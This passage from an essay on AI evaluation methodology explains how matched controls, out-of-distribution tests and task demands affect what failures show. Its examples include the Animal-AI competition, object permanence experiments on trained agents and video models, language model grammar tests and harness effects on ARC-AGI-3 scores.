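| **Matched controls** | A pass supports the claim that its success depends on the feature that separates tests from controls, though it may have learned a response to each | A pass supports the claim that it has the capability, as far as the tasks exclude the listed rivals |

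Neither controls nor out-of-distribution testing can replace the other. Without controls, an agent that always turns left will pass an out-of-distribution test with purple walls if the ball still rolls left. An agent that has practised on both the tests and the controls can produce a perfect pattern of results from memorised responses. Memorised responses are good enough for some purposes. If a warehouse robot will only ever meet situations like those it trained on, its owner may not care whether it has object permanence.

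### The Animal-AI competition

One way to keep agents from training on a test is to hide it. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics did this in 2019, as Crosby and colleagues report. Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They could build any training arenas in the simulator but received only limited information about the test tasks. When they submitted an agent to a private server, they learned only how many tests it had passed. The testbed had 900 tests, consisting of 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each.

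The organisers' baseline was a hand-written program that compared the colours on the left and right of its view and moved towards food and away from harmful objects. The table gives results for 7 of the 12 categories. "Best" is the highest score in each category among entries that beat the baseline overall, and "mean" is the average score of those entries.

| Category | Baseline | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
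| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours around barriers | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| Object permanence | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| New colours and unexpected situations | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |

Most entries used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. They clearly improved on the baseline in detour tasks, where heading straight for food doesn't work, but the best object permanence score was only about a quarter. The agents probably lacked object permanence, but the scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the best entry failed about a quarter of even the introductory tasks, and those tasks are not matched to the object permanence tests.

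In the support and gravity tasks, an agent has to work out where falling or supported food will end up. The better entries averaged 10 points below the baseline. When the organisers watched the agents, they found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, presumably because the food in their training had mostly been on the ground. The low scores may therefore not reflect poor physical reasoning. A matched control with food in plain view on a high platform would have revealed the problem without anyone having to watch the agents.

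Hidden tests can also fall within the training distribution. Each team chose its own training arenas, so a team that happened to build something like a Y-shaped maze had in effect practised for that category. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, built arenas by hand, studied his agent's behaviour on his own tests, and gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. This is clever engineering, but it makes success on ramp tasks harder to interpret, since an agent that tends to go up will sometimes reach food on a ramp without having planned to.

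The organisers published all 900 tests afterwards and began preparing a new hidden set. In a 2025 paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues used some of the published tests to train agents. They trained the agents on one version of each of the 300 tasks and tested them on all three versions, so a third of the tests had already appeared in training. Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, would have come 25th of 64 in the competition. A standard PPO agent would have come 61st, one place below an agent that chose its actions at random.

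Training on the test tasks therefore doesn't guarantee passing them. But a pass by Dreamer-v3 would still be weaker evidence of capability than the same pass by the winner, whose developer had never seen the tests. Little can be concluded about the algorithms from the ranking either, because the winning agent also used a version of PPO. It had its own network design, sharper images, different training arenas and 70 million training steps instead of 25 million, and nobody can tell from the two scores which of these made the difference.

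### Atari games made easier

Agents have beaten human scores in Atari games for years, but researchers usually test them on the same game they trained on. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, modified the games, mostly making them easier. When an agent fails an easier version, the failure can't be explained by added difficulty, as it could be with a harder version.

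In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height. Earlier experiments had shown that trained agents rely on this cue to locate the ball. An agent still appears to attend sensibly to the game in images of which parts of the screen influence it, because these highlight the ball and both paddles. In the modified game, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. This removes the cue without changing the agent's own task. Other versions stop all the cars in Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the deadly monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo.

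To check that the changes did not make the games harder, Delfosse and colleagues recruited at least eight people for each of 15 games. (They give the total as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) The participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified version for 15. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. Scores fell slightly in Bankheist, where the modified version added police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout.

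The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. Those trained with the IMPALA algorithm lost more than half their score in 10 of the same 15 modified games, and the other standard agents lost even more. An agent can still score highly after a steep drop, since IMPALA's average over a larger set of modified games stayed above that of expert human players.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size, instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most rule changes still lowered their scores considerably. The most robust type, which chose its moves with decision trees, kept its losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Problems with perception therefore seem to explain only part of the standard agents' difficulty.

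The human players control for difficulty, but they had a different training distribution. A person who has played Freeway for half an hour has also seen parked cars all their life. The agent has only seen moving ones, so a change that makes the game trivial for people is a distribution shift for the agent. The results are good evidence that these agents' policies depend on details of the original games. They are weaker evidence for the comparison in the title, because the people and the agents differ in their experience as well as in how they learn from it.

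Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their variations have no common scale of difficulty, so the size of a drop in performance is hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that future agents may overfit to the published variations. Because the original source code is not public, they had to make their changes by overwriting the memory of a running game. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit objects and rules directly, which should make it easier to give each change its own control. For example, an experimenter could train an agent on a version of Pong with an added object that is the same size as the opponent's paddle but moves without following the ball, then freeze the paddle in one test and the added object in another.

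## Experiments on object permanence in trained agents

In 2024, Voudouris and colleagues compared trained agents with children, using matched controls and leaving hidden rewards out of the agents' training. The agents attempted 4,202 tasks, 1,830 of which required object permanence. An earlier comparison in the same simulator had only 90 such tasks for agents and 4 for children, whereas the children in this one played 38.

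### Ten agents and thirty children

Voudouris and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3. One might expect Dreamer-v3's model of its surroundings to help it with objects that move out of sight. Each algorithm produced five agents, one for each of five *curricula*, or sets of training tasks:

| Agent | Training tasks | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO 1, Dreamer 1 | All basic tasks | 2 million |
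| PPO 2, Dreamer 2 | All basic tasks and 300 controls | 4 million |
| PPO 3, Dreamer 3 | All basic tasks and all controls | 8 million |
| PPO 4, Dreamer 4 | All basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hidden-reward tests | 6 million |
| PPO 5, Dreamer 5 | All basic tasks, all controls and 300 hidden-reward tests | 10 million |

The hidden-reward tests were out of distribution for agents 1 to 3. Agents 4 and 5 had trained on 300 of these tests, which were also part of the final evaluation.

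The 30 children were aged 4 to 7, and half were 5. They used a small hand-held controller to collect fruit for a farmer. They began with a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat as often as they liked, and then played the 38 tests. Half the children played the tests in one random order, and the rest played them in the reverse order. The paper gives a total of 51 tasks, though the tasks it lists add up to 49.

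### What each agent passed

An agent or child passed a task by collecting every reward in it. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. "Seen" means the controls, in which the reward stays in view, and "hidden" means the tests.

| | Basic | Cup, seen | Cup, hidden | Grid, seen | Grid, hidden | Chick, seen | Chick, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
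| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 28.3 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 |
| PPO 2 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO 3 | 37.4 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| PPO 4 | 10.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| PPO 5 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
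| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heuristic agent | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The grid task, in which a reward drops into one of several holes, gives the clearest result. Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% of the controls, almost exactly the same share as the children. When the holes were deep enough to hide the reward, the children still passed 69.2%, but Dreamer 3 passed only 5.7%, or 11 of 192 tests. Dreamer 3 would have passed about 135 if hiding the reward had made no difference. The heuristic agent, which forgets a reward as soon as it is out of sight, fell from 58.0% to 3.9%, so Dreamer 3's results look much like those of a program with no memory.

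An agent that steered as well as Dreamer 3 but chose holes at random would do slightly better than Dreamer 3 did. If layouts with 4, 8 and 12 holes were equally common, this agent would pick the right hole about 15% of the time and pass about 11% of the tests.

In the chick task, a ball rolls to one side and may end up behind a wall. The heuristic agent, which has no memory, passed 48.6% of the tests by going around walls. Dreamer 3 passed 21.4%, well above the random agents' 3.1%, but this is not evidence of object permanence, because the heuristic agent scored more than twice as high.

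Dreamer 4's results are harder to interpret. It passed 25.4% of the chick tests and 26.6% of the controls, so hiding the ball hardly affected it, as one would expect from an agent that has object permanence but steers badly. However, it had trained on some of the tests and scored far below the heuristic agent, and its pass rate on the grid task fell from 20.8% to 5.7%. A habit of looking behind walls, learned from the training tests, would explain all of these results.

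### Which failures are informative

None of the ten trained agents passed more than 6.5% of the cup controls, in which they could see the reward all along, while the random agents passed 12.5%. Because of this floor effect, the trained agents' failures on the cup tests provide no evidence about whether they have object permanence. The cup tests make up 1,512 of the 1,830 hidden-reward tests, so about 83% of those tests were uninformative for the trained agents.

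On the grid task, six of the ten agents passed at least 20% of the controls, and all six did much worse when the reward was hidden. The other four passed fewer than 10% of the controls, so their scores could not have dropped much.

The agents' results on the basic tasks suggest that something went wrong in training. Every curriculum included all of these tasks, yet only PPO 1 and Dreamer 1, which trained on nothing else, did well. PPO 5 and Dreamer 5 had the most training but passed only 5.3% and 9.8% of them, while agents that moved at random passed 34.4%. One possible cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. This would also explain why Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% of the grid controls but only 18.3% of the basic tasks. Because the agents failed at such simple tasks, their results cannot show what PPO or Dreamer-v3 could learn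 about hidden objects with better training.

Each combination of algorithm and curriculum also had only one trained agent. Dreamer 3 may have done better than Dreamer 5 because of its curriculum, or because its training run happened to go better. Several runs of each combination would have shown how much the results vary by chance.

Voudouris and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 both beat the random agents on the hidden grid tests at the 5% level, but a Bonferroni correction for the ten trained agents would lower the threshold to 0.5%, which neither result meets. This correction would slightly weaken the case for object permanence in these agents. It would not affect the large drops from controls to tests.

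The controls are the weak point in the children's results. The children played one cup control, two grid controls and two chick controls, all in the tutorial. Their 47.2% on the cup control is consistent with 17 passes in 36 plays, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Because they played the controls first, practice may also have raised their test scores and hidden some drop in performance from losing sight of the reward. Even so, practice alone seems unlikely to explain their 69.2% on the hidden grid tests, since the tutorial never showed them which hole a hidden reward was in.

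The published table also pools the chick tests with and without a blackout, so the 68.2% does not show how well the children did on the blackout tests alone.

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust evidence of object permanence, and limit their negative conclusion to the training settings and curricula they used. The data support a somewhat narrower claim. Dreamer 3 could reach a reward in a hole when the reward was visible, but usually could not when it had to remember which hole the reward had fallen into. Five other agents showed the same pattern less clearly. It is still unclear whether the agents lacked object permanence, forgot the location on the way down the ramp, or were confused by the look of the deeper holes.

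### Language models in the same arena

Steering was an even bigger problem in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), where language models controlled an agent in Animal-AI. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script, for example to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units, and could also write down its reasoning. The simulator ran the script and sent back a new picture.

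The experiment used 40 tasks from the Animal-AI competition, four from each of ten levels, and each model attempted every task three times. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 had attempted the same tasks. The models passed some of the simplest tasks, which required fetching food or choosing between rewards. They only occasionally passed tasks on the level for object permanence and working memory, where the children did far better.

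This is weak evidence that the models lacked object permanence. Mecattaf and colleagues report that the models often lined up almost correctly with a reward, narrowly missed it and had to turn round. The models also received no pictures while a script was running, so a ball could drop out of sight between one picture and the next. They were limited to 30 scripts per attempt, whereas the children could adjust their course at every moment.

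The sample was also small. A model that failed all 12 attempts on a level could still have a true pass rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. If its three attempts at each task always ended the same way, the upper limit would be about 53%, because the 12 attempts would give only four independent results.

In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example with pictures to the prompt, to match the introductory video the children had watched. The example made no notable difference on the first three levels. They suggest training models to steer before retesting them, and using the object permanence battery described earlier, which, unlike the four tasks on the object permanence level, has matched controls.

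### Measuring surprise instead of action

A system that only watches cannot fail because it steers badly. Psychologists have long tested infants this way, by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, adapted this method for a neural network called PLATO. They trained it to predict the next frame of short computer-generated videos, and measured its surprise by how wrong its predictions were:

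surprise = sum over all frames of (predicted frame − actual frame)²

In the test called "object persistence", a plank falls over an object and hides it. In the possible video, the plank comes to rest propped up on the object. In the impossible video, it ends up flat on the floor, as if the object had vanished. A second pair of videos starts with an empty floor. The plank ends up flat in the possible video and propped up in the impossible one, as if an object had appeared under it.

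The experimenters made the impossible videos by cutting the two possible ones at a frame they had in common and swapping the endings. Together, the two impossible videos contain the same frames as the two possible ones, and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. If a network's measured surprise depended only on seeing propped-up planks or on sudden changes from one frame to the next, it would be equal for both kinds of video. To tell them apart better than chance, the network has to use information from before the object was hidden.

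On persistence, PLATO's measured surprise was higher for the impossible videos in 67.8% of 5,000 sets, averaged over five training runs, where chance is 50%. It did better on continuity, scoring 89.1%. A comparison network that represented each scene as a whole, rather than as separate objects, scored 51% on persistence.

Piloto and colleagues also kept the test events out of the 300,000 training videos, although these did include curtains that hid objects and containers that fell over them. Without further training, PLATO scored 97% and 79% on two versions of a similar test that another research group had made, with new objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. In preliminary work with training videos that were closer to the tests, the gap between PLATO and networks that did not represent objects separately was considerably smaller, so an evaluator who used only those videos could easily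 have missed it.

Unlike an infant, however, PLATO received a *segmentation mask* with each frame, which marks the pixels that belong to each object and gives the object the same number throughout the video. An object that disappeared therefore came back with its old number, so part of the tracking was already done. The masks alone did not produce the effect, since PLATO showed none before its predictor was trained. But the comparison network had no masks, so its lower score could be due to the missing masks as well as to how it represented scenes. Piloto and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with masks but no processing of relations between objects also failed, which makes the masks a less likely explanation.

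Tests of surprise also measure something different from tests of action. PLATO's predictions contained some information about the hidden object, but PLATO never had to use that information to get anything. An agent like Dreamer 3 might pass a test of surprise and still fail to go to the right hole.

### Video models on an old and a new benchmark

Researchers have since applied the same method to much larger video models. The 2019 benchmark IntPhys uses simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses photorealistic ones, keeps objects out of sight for longer and, in many videos, moves the camera. Besides permanence, it tests whether models expect objects to keep their shape, move continuously and not pass through one another.

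As in PLATO's tests, the videos come in sets of four, so that an ending that is possible in one video is impossible in another. There is also a held-out set of 344 videos for which the researchers did not release the answers, to keep them out of training data. The table gives accuracy on all the principles together, with chance at 50%:

| | IntPhys (2019) | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
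|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The first three are video models tested by their prediction errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a language model that accepts video, and the experimenters asked it whether each video was plausible.

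Even the small margins above 50% may be partly luck. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs of videos (two for each of 253 scenes), the best of twelve independent runs would average about 53.6%, close to V-JEPA's score. The real runs were probably not independent, so the effect may be smaller. The held-out set avoids this problem because each model had only one run, but with 172 pairs the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so V-JEPA 2's 56.4% could also be chance.

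V-JEPA's fall from 98.3% to 53.8% shows that its success on the first benchmark depended on something about those videos, but not what that was. The new scenes are harder to see clearly and require longer memory, and the new benchmark has no matched versions in which the impossible event happens in plain view. If V-JEPA failed to notice a ball vanishing in full view in these scenes, its failure with hidden balls would be uninformative about object permanence, like the trained agents' failures on the cup tests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

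### What a video model predicts behind the screen

A single score for a whole video does not show what a model expects while an object is hidden. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore examines the predictions themselves, mainly in V-JEPA 2. This model has an *encoder*, which turns the visible parts of a video into numerical codes, and a *predictor*, which fills in the codes for the missing parts.

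The experimenters showed the model a moving ball and then hid the strip of the picture containing the ball's path. They compared the model's prediction for that strip with two versions, one in which the ball kept moving and one in which it vanished, to see which it resembled more. As a control, they repeated this with scenes that had never contained a ball.

One of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2 favoured the ball's presence in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later. The control scores were 30% and 0%, so even the first figure partly reflects a bias towards predicting a ball. With a stationary ball, the predictor favoured its presence in 41% of scenes on average from about half a second onwards, whereas copying the last visible picture would have given 97%.

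The missing information did reach the predictor. For three and a half seconds after a ball went into a box and the box closed, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's codes that the ball was inside, with 91–100% accuracy. The encoder's classifier found the ball in 2% of scenes when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed. Evaluators would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model keeps track of the ball, depending on whether they looked only at the encoder or only at the predictions.

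The result also depends on how much of the scene is visible to the model. During its original training, about 90% of each video was hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much of the test scenes, the same model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds, although models of the other two sizes still lost track of it almost immediately. The main test therefore differed from the model's training in a way unrelated to object permanence.

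One of the controls exposed a confound in the results for another model, Cosmos-Predict1-4B. When a ball went into a box that then moved and opened, Cosmos assigned a much higher probability to a ball being inside than when the box had never held one. This difference apparently reflected only the presence of a ball somewhere in the scene, rather than memory of where it went, because the probability was about as high in a second control, where the ball rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the probability was higher after the ball had gone in than in either control.

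### Training a model to keep hidden objects

If a model loses track of hidden objects, developers can train it on videos of hidden objects, but evaluators then have to find out what it learned. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that generate short scenes about hidden or solid objects. In one scene, a ball sits under one of three identical cups on a turntable. The turntable makes half a turn, and the video generator has to continue the scene by lifting the cup that hides the ball. One commercial system, Seedance 2.5, rotated the turntable correctly but then showed the ball under the cup at the front, where the ball had started.

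Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, PWM-WROP, on 1.5 million clips and compared it with 13 other video generators on 300 new clips. Twenty people judged pairs of continuations without knowing which system had made them. PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four systems that directly continue a given video, well ahead of the next best.

The 300 test clips came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, two from each. They are held out from PWM-WROP's training, but they are out-of-distribution only for systems that have never trained on these scenes. PWM-WROP may have learned how hidden objects behave in general, or only how these 150 scenes end. The judges also weighed permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the written description, so they may have preferred a video for reasons unrelated to hidden objects.

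Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in design could also explain PWM-WROP's lead over the other systems. The comparison does not include the original Cosmos3-Nano, the model they built PWM-WROP from. Testing it would show how much the training added, and testing both models on scenes from new programs would show how well that improvement generalizes.

Xie and Alanwar compared different kinds of training. They trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes in which a ball goes into a box. Its predictions then included the ball in 100% of test scenes, up from at most 17%, and in at most 2% of controls. The same program generated the training and test scenes. With natural video as the background, the predictions included the ball in 85–97% of test scenes, so the improvement did not depend entirely on the training backgrounds.

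The same training raised one model's score on the 2019 version of IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without the box task raised it to about 94%, and so did training on scenes in which nothing moved. The higher score therefore does not show that a model has learned to keep track of hidden objects.

In a final experiment, Xie and Alanwar used videos of real hands with a coin added to the palm. They first trained the predictor on clips in which the hand closed over a coin and clips in which there was never a coin. The predictor then predicted a coin in 75% of hands that had closed over one, and in every hand from which the coin had been removed before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will show one when it opens, a rule that was always right in training.

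They then added clips of the coin being taken away, and trained the encoder as well, because it had been losing the coin once the hand closed. The new model told the three cases apart perfectly in eight unseen hand closings. It did nearly as well with two people who were not in its training clips, though on only four closings. On the 2019 IntPhys benchmark, two training runs of this model scored 27.2% and 30.6%, well below chance.

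## When failure does not show that a capability is missing

The model that Xie and Alanwar trained on hands and coins scored well below chance on IntPhys, which means its answers were not random. Its prediction errors must usually have been larger for possible videos than for impossible ones, so it responded to some difference between them, but in the wrong direction. A low score has several possible causes, and lacking the tested capability is only one of them.

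Psychologists discuss such cases by distinguishing competence, their word for capability, from performance. When a creature fails a test, they ask whether it lacked the competence, or had it but could not show it because the test also required something else.

### What a task demands besides the capability

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the term *task demand* for a feature of a task that creates difficulties unrelated to the capacity the task is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the task harder without adding a task demand, because handling large numbers is part of arithmetic. Word problems add one because the pupil also has to read. A test with fewer task demands therefore measures the intended capacity more purely, but is not necessarily more lenient.

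Language models may also get sums wrong because of how the digits are split, a difficulty people don't face. The models process text in *tokens*, chunks of characters that often occur together, so a common number such as 100 may be a single token while a long number is split into several. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that models add large numbers much better when evaluators reduce this problem.

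Demands add up quickly. Suppose that an agent with object permanence remembers where the ball went 70% of the time, steers there successfully 80% of the time and finishes within the time limit 90% of the time. If these are independent, it passes

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%

of the tests. If agents without object permanence pass 10% of the time, a single failure lowers an evaluator's confidence that the agent has it from 50% to only about 36%. If the evaluator makes the test easier to remember, steer through and finish, so that each of the three figures rises to 95%, the same failure lowers confidence to about 14%.

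### Infants that do not search

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that young infants do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it completely. He concluded that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects still exist. But searching also requires an infant to remember the toy and coordinate several movements, such as pulling the cloth away and then reaching. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that many later psychologists blamed these demands for the failures.

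The two explanations make different predictions. If infants forget the toy, they should do better when they can search immediately. If they cannot coordinate the movements, they should also fail when the cover is transparent and the toy stays in view.

Looking-time studies, the method that Piloto and colleagues adapted for PLATO, do not require infants to search for a hidden object. In studies from the mid-1980s onwards, some of them with five-month-olds, an object went behind a screen, where there was a solid barrier. Infants looked longer when the object seemed to have passed through the barrier than when the barrier had stopped it. Many psychologists infer that the infants kept the hidden object in mind and expected it to stop.

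Critics doubt this inference, since an infant may look longer at the impossible display because it is more novel or striking, without having expected anything about the hidden object. In 2022 the psychologist Markus Paulus suggested that researchers give up the method. Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, reply that such critics propose a different perceptual explanation for each experiment and overlook the consistent pattern across them. They also point to controls. In one experiment, six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face had become a ball, or the reverse, but not when the face was upside down, although the visual change was just as large.

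Looking-time studies could all share a flaw in the measure, so even a large number of them does not settle the matter. Results from other measures are more persuasive. Infants tended to bang an object that had apparently passed through a wall and to drop one that had apparently defied gravity. If they had simply found the events striking, it is hard to see why they would have explored the objects so differently. When experimenters revealed a hole in the wall that explained the event, the infants no longer preferred the surprising object.

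Stahl and Kibbe concede that some individual results may have perceptual explanations and that others, such as the finding that infants understand false beliefs, have not replicated reliably. On balance, the evidence supports looking time as a measure of expectations when the controls are good. It also makes Piaget's search task a poor basis for denying that young infants know anything about hidden objects. Still, an infant might retain enough about a toy to be surprised by its absence but not enough to guide a search. So part of the dispute is about how much an infant must be able to do with the information to count as having object permanence.

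### Dogs that follow the container

Dogs seemed to lack object permanence because they did badly in a test called *invisible displacement*. The experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there, and shows the dog the empty container. To find the reward, the dog has to infer that the experimenter left it behind the screen.

Dogs, however, tend to watch the container rather than the place where the reward ends up. Corsin Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that using such a container made dogs do worse even in visible displacement tasks, where they can see the reward being moved. This comparison was well chosen because it kept the suspected distraction but removed the need to infer anything about an unseen object.

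This result makes the original failures weak evidence that dogs lack object permanence, but it is not evidence that they have it, because a dog with no idea where hidden things go could also be distracted by a container. The evidence that dogs do have object permanence comes from later studies with several independent measures, which Thomas Zentall and Kristina Pattison reviewed in 2016. Likewise, an evaluator who finds a fault in a test that an agent failed still needs a better test to find out whether the agent has the capability.

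### Language models that know more than they answer

Evaluators can measure a language model's grammatical knowledge in two ways. A model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so an evaluator can check whether it gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "chairs". Or the evaluator can put both sentences in a prompt, numbered, and ask which is more grammatical. The second method demands more of the model, which has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and answer with the right number.

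Hu and Frank used both methods on 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). None had received further training to follow instructions. They asked each question twice, with the sentences in opposite orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. The probability method generally gave better results. When prompted, models from the Pythia and OLMo families scored barely above chance. An evaluator who had used only prompts might have concluded that these models could not tell the sentences apart.

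The main question was whether demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* in log odds:

demand gap = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is accuracy with the less demanding method and *q* is accuracy with the more demanding one. The gap is about 1.19 for a small model that scores 80% and 55%, and about 0.46 for a large one that scores 90% and 85%. The same change in accuracy is larger in log odds near 100% than near 50%, so the gap does not shrink merely because both scores approach the maximum.

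The gap between scores on the less and more demanding methods tended to shrink as models grew for grammar, for predicting the last word of a passage and for analogies between patterns of digits. In the digit task, the less demanding method compared the probabilities of given answers, and the more demanding one had the model write its own. The trend was only just significant at the 5% level for grammar, and it was not significant for a fourth task, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. For the Pythia models, the gap stayed roughly flat in several tasks. When Hu and Frank tested one OLMo model at ten stages of its training, it performed well earlier under the less demanding methods in both tasks, digit analogies and word prediction. A capability that seems to emerge suddenly at a certain size may therefore have been present in smaller models that failed because the test was too demanding.

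Results from the probability method can also have other explanations. A model could assign a higher probability to "that chair" than to "that chairs" because the first pair of words is much more common, without having learned a general rule of agreement. To rule this out, evaluators would need sentences in which the ungrammatical version contains the more common word pairs. The prompt is still a valid test of a different capability, judging grammar on request. A user who wants essays corrected needs that capability, and a small model that fails the prompt may well lack it.

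A change of format can raise scores by making guessing easier. Suppose a model writes the right answer to 10% of problems but picks it from two options 60% of the time. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing right, then

*k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

With two options, *g* is 50%, so *k* is 20%. Most of the apparent 50-point improvement comes from lucky guesses. Hu and Frank's grammar comparison avoids this problem because chance was 50% with both methods.

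### One model and two harnesses

Results on *ARC-AGI-3* suggest that demand gaps still matter for the strongest models, even if they shrink as models improve. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to act to find out what the objects do and how to win.

A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is

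level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Any demand that makes a model waste actions therefore lowers its score steeply, even if it wins in the end.

A model plays through a *harness*, software that determines what it receives, what it can remember and which tools it has. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write for itself. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's own software also preserved the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

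| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results with each harness, at different levels of effort. The harnesses differ by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run instead of averaging several. That may also be why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little in the Standard harness.

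Astra's failures with the Standard harness are poor evidence that it could not work out the rules of the games, since the same model solved nearly all of them with the adapter. It more likely lost information between moves. Even on the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, which would make sense if the Standard harness often made it repeat work.

Which figure better represents Astra's capability depends on the claim. The 99.9% is better evidence about whether the model can learn games of this kind when it keeps its train of thought, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the model and its memory software produced that score together. The 62.7% shows how well the model does when it must also decide what to write down and then rely on its notes. ARC Prize expects a general intelligence to be able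 to do this, so under its definition note-taking is part of the capability being tested.

The Standard harness also gives every provider's model the same interface, so its figures are the ones to use for comparing models. The Astra score to compare with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is therefore 62.7%, not 99.9%. But the same interface can still place different demands on different models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

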